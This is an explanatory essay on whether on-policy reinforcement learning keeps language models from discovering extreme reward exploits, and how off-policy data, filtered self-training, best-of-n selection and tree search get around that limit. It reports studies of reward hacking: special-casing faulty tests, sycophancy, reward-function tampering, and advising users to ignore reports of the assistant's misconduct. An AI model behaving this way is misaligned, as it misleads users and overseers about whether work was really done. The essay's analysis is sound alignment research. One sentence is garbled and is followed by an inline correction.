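# Off-policy, replayed and distilled training data as ways around the exploration limits of on-policy training

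## Why would on-policy training miss an exploit that the model never tries?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a program or a person gives each attempt a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to teach programs to play games and robots to move. They also use it on language models after pretraining, a longer first stage in which the model learns to predict text.

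Researchers call the model in training a *policy*, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model's situation is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, and its action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). A response is a sequence of these actions, and the full record of one attempt is a *trajectory*.

Training nearly always uses a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the *true reward*, which would measure whether the model had really done the task. For example, a team that wants working software may reward code for passing a set of tests, because checking every program by hand is impractical. An *exploit* is behaviour that scores high on the proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Using an exploit is called *reward hacking*.

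There is reason to expect the most bizarre exploits to score highest. Eliezer Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Edge instantiation*, which he last edited in 2016, uses that name for the tendency of the top-scoring solution to be an extreme one that nobody wanted. For example, if the reward is for a short running time, better algorithms lower the measured time somewhat, but a program that overwrites the timer gets the lowest measurement.

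Whether training ever reaches such an extreme depends partly on where its data come from. *On-policy data* are behaviour that the current version of the policy has just produced. *Off-policy data* are training behaviour from any other source, such as an older version of the policy, a search procedure, a person or another model. A policy trained only on its own current behaviour learns nothing about actions it does not take. This is a weakness, but some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, also see it as a kind of protection. If the policy never overwrites the timer, it never receives a reward for doing so, and that reward cannot shape its behaviour.

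### The update and what it leaves out

The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy by following the slope of its expected reward. REINFORCE is the plainest of them and PPO a widely used one. Write $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces the trajectory $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ for that trajectory's reward. The expected reward is then $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is

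$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient theorem. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes a trajectory more likely. The reward sets how far to move in that direction, and the average runs over trajectories that the policy itself produces. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) starts from this theorem to analyze how slowly policy gradient methods can learn.

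No algorithm can sum over every possible trajectory, so in practice it draws $N$ of them and averages:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(\tau_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i).$$

A trajectory that is not among the $N$ sampled has no term in this sum, so its reward, however large, does not affect the update.

The probability of an unsampled trajectory can still change. For example, most practical algorithms subtract an average from the reward, so training lowers the probability of a below-average attempt. The freed probability spreads over all other trajectories, including an untried exploit. This increase does not depend on the exploit's reward.

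The other way matters more, and it comes from the network using the same parameters for everything it does. An update that makes one trajectory more likely therefore changes the probability of others too. To first order, an update of step size $\alpha$ on a sampled trajectory $\tau$ changes the log-probability of another trajectory $\tau'$ by $\alpha R(\tau)$ times the inner product of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau')$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, rewarding one trajectory makes the other more likely. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) measures the same kind of overlap between parts of a learning problem by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. Learning one part helps with the other if the cosine is positive and hinders it if the cosine is negative. So "behaviour like the sampled behaviour" has a fairly exact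 meaning, but the likeness depends on the network's parameters and may not match what a person would call similar.

### The argument in three premises

With those pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. On-policy updates raise only behaviour that the policy has sampled, or behaviour like it.
2. The extreme exploit lies outside the policy's practical support for the whole run. (Practical support is the set of behaviours likely enough to appear at least once in the samples that the run draws.)
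3. Nothing else in training puts the exploit there.

Therefore training does not instil the extreme exploit.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but it covers only exploits that meet premise 2. It doesn't apply to a coding model that already special-cases a test now and then, since the model's next batch of samples may well contain the behaviour and a reward for it. The words "or behaviour like it" also leave a gap between premises 1 and 2. If the extreme exploit resembles a mild one that the policy does sample, rewarding the mild one may make the extreme one likely enough to be sampled too.

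Premise 3 fits ordinary training practice least well. Developers fine-tune on human-written answers before reinforcement learning starts, search over many candidate answers, store old experience for later updates, and train one model to imitate another. Any of these can expose the policy to a trajectory that it would not have produced by itself.

### Turner's far-away drug

The best-known use of the exploration point is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues against the idea that reinforcement learning naturally produces agents whose main aim is to get reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward, such as one that would take the reward for eating pizza over the pizza. He claims that deep reinforcement learning will not make agents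 value reward primarily and for its own sake. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led up to it. When a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the heuristics that found the rubbish and moved the arm. It would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot had already been acting on them.

The natural objection is that reinforcement learning has convergence theorems. Under certain conditions, these guarantee that an algorithm will arrive at the policy with the highest reward. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps a table estimating the future reward from each state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. In his example, there is a huge reward for taking a drug on the other side of the world. The value of that distant state spreads backwards one step at a time until it reaches the agent's current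 state, and the agent sets off. Under the theorem's conditions, the agent must end up crossing the world to take the drug.

People mostly do not do this, and Turner explains that the theorems' conditions fail. Value iteration covers every action because it sweeps over a complete table, but a learner in the real world has to explore. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon die, so a sensible agent does not explore that way, and the reward for the drug has no effect on an agent that never takes it. He draws the same conclusion about wireheading, where an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. He writes that the theorems do not apply "even in spirit".

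*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a guarantee for the simplest case, a single choice among $K$ actions. If the policy starts with equal probability on every action, then after $t$ updates its expected reward falls short of the best by at most $5K^2/t$. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, which include a term for every action, even those the policy has never tried. For a language model, $K$ is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens, so a bound that scales with $K^2$ is too loose to guarantee anything about a real training run.

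Turner made this point in support of a different approach to alignment. In a related essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that designers do not need an objective that would be safe for a clever agent to optimise directly. The exploration point is one reason to think so, because if training never reaches the edge cases of the reward function, errors there may do no harm.

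In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay's claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, in which the agent does not plan with a predictive model of its surroundings. An agent that does plan could work out that the drug is rewarding without ever having tried it. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner also conceded that he had not accounted for how much a language model already knows about reward from pretraining.

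In the same later post, Turner says that his essay was about agents that seek the reward signal itself, and that it was never a prediction about specification gaming, his term for unintended solutions such as hard-coded test answers. The three-premise argument is broader than his claim because it covers any extreme exploit, whatever the policy's motive, so his essay supports only part of it. The two categories can also be hard to separate. One reader replied with the case of a model that was supposed to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero, and it is hard to say whether that is an unintended solution or tampering with the reward. The exploration argument applies either way, because it depends only on whether the behaviour ever appears in the samples.

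Turner's reply to one anticipated question also shows how much the argument depends on premise 2. He accepts that if the agent happens to hit its reward button while exploring early on, training would make it more likely to hit the button again. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model what pressing it would do. So the protection depends on someone keeping the agent from trying the exploit.

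### The reply from Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the 2022 essay that incomplete exploration does not plausibly lead a system to learn the task instead of the reward "unless the reward function is perfectly aligned with task completion in practice". He argued that the two differ all the time because graders make mistakes and tests miss bugs. On-policy samples therefore already contain cases where the behaviour that scores best is not the behaviour that does the task best, and the policy can encounter them without unusual exploration. He also expects that a system with a good understanding of the world would score higher by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by simply trying to do the task, so gradient descent would favour choosing actions for reward over time.

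Steve Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, defended a narrower version of Turner's point. In an agent's first few examples, reward may correlate almost perfectly with doing the task. The agent might come to want the task, the reward, or some of each, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. If it comes to want the task and can foresee the effects of training, it may deliberately avoid exploring situations where reward and task diverge, much as a person avoids an addictive drug for fear of what it would do to them.

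Lukas Finnveden's comment in the same thread seems to me-free readers of the exchange the most useful one, because it separates the cases.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Lukas Finnveden's comment in the same thread is the most useful in the exchange, because it separates the cases."]

Finnveden finds the exploration argument plausible when reward and task diverge only in rare, dramatic situations, such as the AI seizing control of its reward, but much less plausible when small differences are always present. For example, a model that learns from human ratings can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what will please the rater. Byrnes answered that a slightly higher reward need not determine what the model learns, since other features of training, such as regularisation (penalties that favour some parameter settings over others), can outweigh it.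 Christiano's objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that a policy will learn the task and not the reward. It weakens the three premises much less, because they concern one particular behaviour far from anything in the samples, but it does suggest that a policy might move towards that behaviour through small exploits that are rewarded at every step.

### Strict support and practical support

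"Never tries" can't be taken literally, because a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero. Its last step is a softmax, which turns a list of scores (logits) into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Exponentials are always positive, so strictly speaking, every exploit that the model could write down is within its support from the beginning, and premise 2 would be false for all of them.

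Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, make this point about correct answers: many of them lie so far out in the tail that finite sampling will not find them. If a behaviour has probability $p$ on each independent draw, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ draws is

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

If a model produces a behaviour with probability $p$ of one in a million, the chance of sampling it at least once is about 9.5% in 100,000 draws, 63% in a million and 95% in three million. As a rule of thumb, for $N$ draws, a behaviour is inside practical support when $p$ is well above $1/N$ and outside it when $p$ is well below.

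Here $p$ has to be the total probability of all trajectories that amount to the exploit. There may be thousands of ways to write code that tampers with a timer, each of them extremely rare.

The probability $p$ also changes during the run as the policy changes. If it is $p_t$ while the algorithm draws $N_t$ samples, the chance that the exploit appears at least once is roughly $1-\exp(-\sum_t N_t p_t)$. In a run of 100,000 samples, that chance is 9.5% if $p$ stays at one in a million throughout. If $p$ instead rises to one in ten thousand for the last 10,000 samples, because training has rewarded some similar behaviour, the chance is about 66%. This is why premise 2 needs the words "for the whole run".

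Few rates of extreme exploits have been measured, but Turner's later post cites one. Anthropic tried to lead its Claude models by stages towards modifying their own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as evidence that such systems do not care to tamper with their reward. That is a fair reading of motive, but the rate is still high enough for on-policy training to encounter the exploit. A run of 100,000 samples would contain about 24 cases, each with a reward attached. However, the rate comes from a model that had been through earlier stages designed to encourage such behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary model would try the exploit at the start of training.

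Wu and colleagues measured how practical support changes under reinforcement learning, though for correct solutions rather than exploits. They sampled models before and after training, up to thousands of times per question, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the single-attempt accuracy of one model with 1.5 billion parameters from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts per question it solved everything both before and after training. This is *amplification*, a rise in the probability of behaviour that the policy could already sample. A later version of the same model solved 48 questions that its starting point had never solved, but failed on 175 that its starting point had solved. Across six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained models' successes.

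These results fit premise 1, but they do not establish premise 2 for any given exploit. A question with no success in 8,192 attempts may still have a success rate as high as about 0.04%, and a training run can easily draw enough samples to produce a success at that rate. The 48 new solutions may have come from lucky samples during training or from learning that carried over between similar problems, and the experiment does not show which.

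### A bandit with one rare exploit

The effect of rarity is easiest to see in a bandit, a problem with a single choice and an immediate reward. Suppose there are two actions, the exploit with reward 1 and logit $\theta_1$, and ordinary behaviour with reward 0 and logit $\theta_2$. The probability of the exploit is then $p=e^{\theta_1}/(e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2})$, which starts at one in a million.

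The expected reward is simply $p$. Its slope is $p(1-p)$ with respect to $\theta_1$ and $-p(1-p)$ with respect to $\theta_2$. Under the expected policy gradient, with very small steps, the gap between the two logits therefore widens at the rate $2p(1-p)$. A widening of the gap changes $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

Now suppose that someone supplies the exploit as a training example and the algorithm does ordinary supervised learning, which raises $\log p$. The slopes are now $(1-p)$ and $-(1-p)$, the gap widens at the rate $2(1-p)$, and

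$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p(1-p)^2 .$$

Integrating both equations from a starting value of one in a million gives the times below. Time is the step size multiplied by the number of updates.

| Probability of the exploit reaches | Expected policy gradient | Supervised training on the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 250,001 | 0.35 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 499,507 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 500,007 | 5.9 |
| 1 in 2 | 500,013 | 7.4 |

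The policy gradient spends half of its time on the first doubling of the exploit's probability and goes from one in a thousand to one half in the last 500 units. For a small starting probability $p_0$, reaching one half takes roughly $1/(2p_0)$ units with the policy gradient and $\tfrac12(1+\ln(1/p_0))$ with supervised training. Making the exploit ten times rarer at the start therefore makes on-policy training ten times longer, but adds about 1.15 units to supervised training.

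The two equations differ only by a factor of $p$. Both have one factor of $p$ from the softmax, because shifting the logits changes a tiny probability only by a tiny amount. The policy gradient has a second factor because the exploit contributes to the average only as often as the policy produces it. A supplied example gives a full-sized gradient however unlikely the policy was to produce it.

Schaul and colleagues also attribute the extra factor to on-policy data. In their small bandit problems, the speed of learning contains the factor $u(1-u)$ under REINFORCE and $1-u$ under supervised learning, where $u$ is current performance, so the extra factor is $u$. Their bandits have several contexts that share parameters, and the on-policy learner tends to get stuck on long plateaus, mastering one context while making almost no progress on the next. The plateaus disappear when the training actions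 come from a uniformly random policy, or when supervised learning replaces REINFORCE.

If anything, the 500,000 units make on-policy learning look easier than it is, because the expected gradient includes the exploit's small contribution at every step, while a real run learns only from the samples it draws. In this bandit, there is a 90.5% chance that 100,000 draws from the starting policy contain no exploit. Every reward is then zero, so the parameters never change. When the exploit does turn up, that one sample gives the same gradient as a supplied example. With a step size of 0.1, it raises the odds of the exploit by about 22%, but the next one still takes more than 800,000 draws on average.

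Real tasks also reward honest work, which slows learning further. If the reward for the ordinary action is 0.9 instead of 0, the expected gradient shrinks to a tenth and the time to reach a probability of one half rises to about five million units. With three actions, the policy can even move away from the best one at first. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* has an experiment of this kind, and Mei and Osband repeat it with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities of these actions are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy comes close to the optimum within 100 updates. When the first two probabilities are swapped, so that the second-best action starts out five times as likely as the best, the policy first drifts towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. If the best action is an exploit and the second-best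 is an honest solution, this is the protective effect that the exploration argument relies on. But a starting probability of 1% is far inside practical support, and the policy does eventually learn the exploit.

Mei and Osband propose a rule that gives less weight to actions with below-average reward, with a larger reduction for rarer actions. This removes the trap that bad alternatives create. In the two-action bandit, though, the limiting form of their rule gives $dp/dt=2p^2(1-p)^3$, so the second factor of $p$ survives. That factor also survives with off-policy data if the algorithm reweights each supplied example by how likely the current policy was to produce it, a standard correction that recovers the on-policy gradient on average. Outside data get past the exploration limit when the algorithm trains on them at close to full weight.

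## Can a model learn something new from its own best samples?

In *filtered self-training*, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample many answers from a model and train it on the good ones. Every example comes from the policy itself, so the method in its plain form satisfies premise 3, that nothing else puts the exploit in the data. It bears mainly on premise 1, because it raises the question of how far selection alone can move a policy from where it started.

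One round has four steps:

1. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response with the proxy reward.
3. Keep the responses that pass a threshold, or only the best one for each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model to make the kept responses more likely.

The next round samples from the fine-tuned model.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this loop to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. They showed it a few worked examples, had it write out its reasoning on thousands of other problems, and kept the attempts that ended in the right answer. At the start, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time and longer ones almost never. It then improved in stages, generally mastering sums of one length only after mastering those one digit shorter. So a model can learn from its own samples to do things it initially could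 hardly ever do, provided it can learn easier versions of the task first. The smaller GPT-2 couldn't get started on arithmetic with this method.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, drew 100 solutions per school maths problem and kept the correct ones that used different equations. Training on these raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing; it produced about 89 correct solutions per problem, but fewer than three were distinct. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), also from 2023, raised the score threshold for keeping samples over successive fine-tuning steps. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, replaced the threshold with a pass/fail filter and got larger gains on competition maths and coding than from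 human-written solutions, though returns diminished after a couple of rounds.

The method is still in regular use. *LightReasoner* (2025) describes it as common in recent supervised fine-tuning, and *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) uses it to improve a model that has to combine separately learned skills. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for physical tasks, was trained with it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The policy from the first stage writes solutions, filters reduce them to about a million, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model is trained on those before the second stage. These data are off-policy for the fresh copy because a differently trained model wrote them. The copy could therefore pick up an exploit discovered in the first stage before trying it itself, unless the filters caught it. One filter is a language model that rejects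 solutions with shortcuts in their reasoning.

### What a pass/fail filter does to the probabilities

Suppose that the score $r(x,y)$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and that the policy passes with probability $s(x)$. The kept responses then follow the distribution

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{r(x,y)\,\pi(y\mid x)}{s(x)},$$

which is the policy conditioned on success. Singh and colleagues derive this as one half of an expectation-maximization algorithm, a procedure that alternates between reweighting data and fitting a model to them. Fine-tuning is the other half, and if it were exact the new policy would equal $q$.

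A response with zero probability under $\pi$ also has zero probability under $q$. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so in practice a passing response has its probability multiplied by $1/s(x)$ if it is sampled and is missing from the training set otherwise.

The pass/fail filter also leaves the ratio between any two passing responses unchanged, so it gives an exploit no advantage over honest work that passes. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and passes with an exploit one time in a million. After one exact round, the exploit has a probability of about one in 100,000. Further rounds change nothing, because every response now passes.

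The result is very different when honest work cannot pass, for example because a test is wrong. Then $s(x)$ is the probability of the exploit, and if even one exploit is sampled, the training set for that prompt contains nothing else. Milder flaws pass the filter more often. A model that guesses on a five-option multiple-choice question is right about 20% of the time, and the filter then keeps its bad reasoning along with the correct answer. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied responses to find more correct answers, they also got more correct answers with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

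Selection also narrows what the policy will try next. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared filtered self-training with standard reinforcement learning on maths problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, filtered self-training reached 52.3% average accuracy, compared with 52.5% for PPO and 56.3% for GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Filtered self-training improved fastest early on, but its responses quickly became less varied, which limited exploration, and GRPO overtook it. If an exploit is missing from the early samples, this loss of variety probably makes it harder to find later.

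Some ways of widening the samples break premise 3. Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint on problems it had failed, asked for reasoning that led there, and deleted the hint before training. Accuracy on two-digit sums went from under 1% to 32% in one round. Because the model wrote these examples with the hint, they are off-policy for the model without it. Singh and colleagues tried the same method in preliminary experiments and got many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. Yuan and colleagues instead pooled correct solutions from several models, which raised their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses high-scoring samples to choose partly written responses, which the model then continues afresh. The model still writes the continuations itself, but a behaviour that is very rare from the start of a response may be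 common from a well-chosen midpoint.

### Best-of-n and the million-sample catch

Many teams use *best-of-n* selection, which keeps only the highest-scoring of $n$ responses to each prompt. Unlike a pass/fail filter, it favours an exploit that scores higher than an honest response.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact selection probabilities. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n selects $y$ with probability $F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$, since all $n$ draws must score no higher than $y$ and at least one must be $y$. For the top-scoring response, with probability $p$, $F$ is 1 and $F^-$ is $1-p$, so the selection probability is

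$$1-(1-p)^n\le np .$$

This is the same formula that gave the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once in $N$ draws, because best-of-n selects the top response whenever it appears. No response can become more than $n$ times as likely in one round.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the overall shift in the policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. For best-of-n it is at most

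$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The $\log n$ comes from the $n$-fold cap, and the subtracted term is there because most selected responses gain less than the full factor. This expression is an upper bound on the divergence, though earlier papers often treated it as exact. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, however large $n$ is. The bound is nearly exact when each response is very unlikely and $n$ is small enough that repeats are rare.

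For $n=16$ the KL bound is about 1.84. Another training method limited only by this bound could raise an exploit's probability from one in a million to about 16%. Best-of-16 can raise it only to 16 in a million, so the $n$-fold cap is far stricter for rare behaviour.

However, the cap applies to each round separately, and gains compound over rounds. Suppose that an exploit has a one-in-a-million probability on every prompt, that only the exploit gets the highest score, and that fine-tuning reproduces the best-of-16 distribution exactly each time.

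| Round | Probability of the exploit | Equivalent to a single best-of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016% | 16 |
| 2 | 0.026% | 256 |
| 3 | 0.41% | 4,096 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 65,536 |
| 5 | 65% | 1,048,576 |

The last column follows from the formula. Applying the formula twice gives $1-(1-p)^{n^2}$, so five rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one selection from $16^5$, or about a million, draws.

Exact reproduction is limited by sampling, because fine-tuning can only reproduce samples that were drawn. In the first round, the exploit appears on average once in about a million samples, or 62,500 prompts at 16 samples each. A round with 1,000 prompts draws 16,000 samples and has a 1.6% chance of containing the exploit. If none of the samples contain it, the kept responses won't either, and the smooth growth in the table never begins.

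A lucky draw has the opposite effect. If the exploit appears once among those 16,000 samples, it is one of the 1,000 kept responses, and exact imitation would raise its probability to 0.1%, a thousand times its starting value. The next two rounds would raise it to about 1.6% and then 23%. Filtered self-training therefore amplifies an exploit quickly once it is in the data, but does not change how long the policy takes to produce the first one. *SimHack* (2026), a method for predicting before training when reward hacking will become detectable, is broadly consistent with this. The onset moved when researchers changed the number of sampled attempts or the learning rate, and the method predicted those shifts.

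Best-of-n selection can exploit milder reward flaws without drawing a rare sample. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that selecting against an imperfect learned reward sometimes lowered the true reward as soon as $n$ rose above one. The errors it exploited were already common in the model's ordinary responses.

### Training on one exploit can raise others

The calculations so far treat each behaviour separately, but premise 1 also covers "behaviour like" what the policy has sampled. How much that clause covers depends on how readily a model trained on small exploits starts using other exploits that training never rewarded.

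In 2024, a group of researchers tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, with filtered self-training. They called it expert iteration, a name that elsewhere implies a search procedure, but they used only best-of-5 sampling. Four training datasets rewarded mild exploits:

- agreeing with a user's stated opinion;
- agreeing with a user's factual mistake;
- telling people what they believed about an event when the truth was different;
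- choosing the answer that, according to the prompt, the grader would score highest.

Four held-out datasets tested for more serious misbehavior. In two, the model could choose an unethical action that would win approval or a reward. In the third, it could choose code that special-cased a faulty test over a correct solution, and in the fourth, it could tell a user to ignore an email reporting the assistant's misconduct.

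The researchers fine-tuned the model for 15 rounds, each time on 100 of its own high-scoring responses per training dataset. Reward hacking on the held-out datasets rose 2.6-fold on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 points on the code task. The model's written reasoning also referred more often to what the user or grader believed and to how the answer would be evaluated, which may be what carried over between tasks.

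These rounds reinforced only outputs that the model had produced itself, with no outside examples of exploits. The starting model was not untouched, though. The researchers had first fine-tuned it on about 2,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4 Turbo, to teach it to reason in a hidden scratchpad and to make it less likely to refuse. In a separate test, they skipped the repeated rounds and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo once on 500 of its own answers that agreed with the user. Hacking rose on every dataset except the code and email tasks, the two least like the training data. (They also got transfer by supplying examples of exploits written by another model, which is a matter for the discussion of demonstrations.)

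The experiment shows that "like" can be broad, since flattering a user and choosing special-cased code have little in common on the surface. It is much weaker evidence against premise 2, that the extreme exploit stays outside practical support throughout. Every held-out exploit was an easy choice between a few options, and even the untrained model sometimes chose it. Every prompt used for the self-training was also hackable, which is far from normal practice. If rare behaviour scaled in the same way, which nobody has shown, a 2.6-fold increase would take a one-in-a-million exploit only to 2.6 in a million.

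Later work has found transfer between other pairs of tasks, and sometimes stronger transfer. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Hacking learned in *Countdown-Code* (2026) carried over to standard programming benchmarks, at lower rates on the harder one. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks, then tested it on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a hack can pass. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to have a better character did not prevent the hacking. Language models already produce all of these behaviours at measurable rates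 or with little prompting.

Fine-tuning a model only on honest solutions can still make it hack more often. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test and told it to pass the tests even by special-casing. The model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem, kept only the honest solutions, and fine-tuned the model on these without the instruction. It then hacked more often on new problems from the same set. When they left the instruction in the training prompt, hacking fell.

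The likely reason is that the filter checked only the final code, not the reasoning before it. Half of the kept responses mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Turner, who suggested the experiment, thinks the result supports his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One commenter proposed instead that, on problems where hacking is awkward, the response most inclined towards hacking may be one that considers a hack and then doesn't carry it out, so the filter could still favour a tendency to hack. The model generated the training data under a different prompt, so the data were off-policy for the prompt used in training. The researchers think this procedure is almost certainly not why frontier models hack, and they tested it only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. But training on these hack-free solutions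 increased hacking nearly as much as ordinary training on only hacks.

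## What do search and reflection add?

Filtered self-training selects among attempts that the policy has already made, so it cannot shorten the wait for the first sample of a rare exploit. Tree search and reflection can, because the reward affects which attempts they make as well as which ones enter the training set. Tree search tries out actions and follows their consequences before choosing one, while a language model that reflects receives the score of its last attempt before writing the next.

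### Expert iteration with a tree search

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced *expert iteration* as a loop between a fast policy and a slow search. The policy is a neural network, which they call the apprentice. The search uses the network's guesses to look ahead, and they call it the expert. Each round goes as follows:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the algorithm collects positions from them.
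2. The expert searches from each position and records how it divided its effort among the possible moves.
3. A new apprentice trains to imitate those records.
4. The search starts using the new apprentice's guesses, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

Their expert is a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulated games from the current position. Each simulation picks moves by a formula until it reaches a position the search has not stored. The search then estimates how good that position is, for example by playing random moves to the end of the game, and includes the result in the running average of every move on the path. The next simulation uses the updated averages, so the search concentrates on moves that have turned out well.

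After 10,000 simulations, the share that went through each move becomes the training target. If $n(s,a)$ simulations out of $n(s)$ tried move $a$ in position $s$, the apprentice minimises

$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Training the network to match the search's distribution of simulations over moves is supervised learning, so the gradient lacks the second factor of $p$ that slowed the policy gradient in the two-action bandit. If the network gives a move a probability of one in a million and the search uses 90% of its simulations on that move, the target is 0.9 and the gradient is nearly full-sized.

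Anthony and colleagues tested expert iteration on 9×9 Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Starting from the same network, the method learned stronger policies than REINFORCE, and did so faster. A longer run that started with only the rules produced a program that won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. Later apprentices, playing without any search, also beat experts from earlier in training, so the policy had learned moves that previously took a search to find.

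Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same loop at a much larger scale in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Their program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, starts with random parameters and is given only the rules of the game. Its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 search simulations per move, picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, and trains the network to match those probabilities and predict the result. After nine hours of training on chess, it lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time.

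AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues credit the network with making up for this difference by directing the search towards the most promising lines. This guidance also limits what the search can discover.

### How the policy's own probabilities limit the search

At each step of a simulation, AlphaZero picks the move with the highest value of

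$$Q(a)+c\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)},$$

as *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) writes the rule. $Q(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that tried move $a$, $n(a)$ is their number, $N$ is the total number of simulations at that position, and $c$ is a constant. $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the network's probability for the move before any search, which researchers call the *prior*. The second term is an exploration bonus. It grows as the search continues and shrinks each time the search tries the move.

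Because the formula multiplies the bonus by the prior, a move with a prior near zero gets almost no bonus. How long the search takes to try such a move depends on the formula's constants. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) gives these for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, where $c$ starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with $N$. Suppose the network strongly prefers one move with an average result of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an untried move counts as 0. The wait is then as follows.

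| Prior of the untried move | Simulations before the search first tries it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.6 billion |

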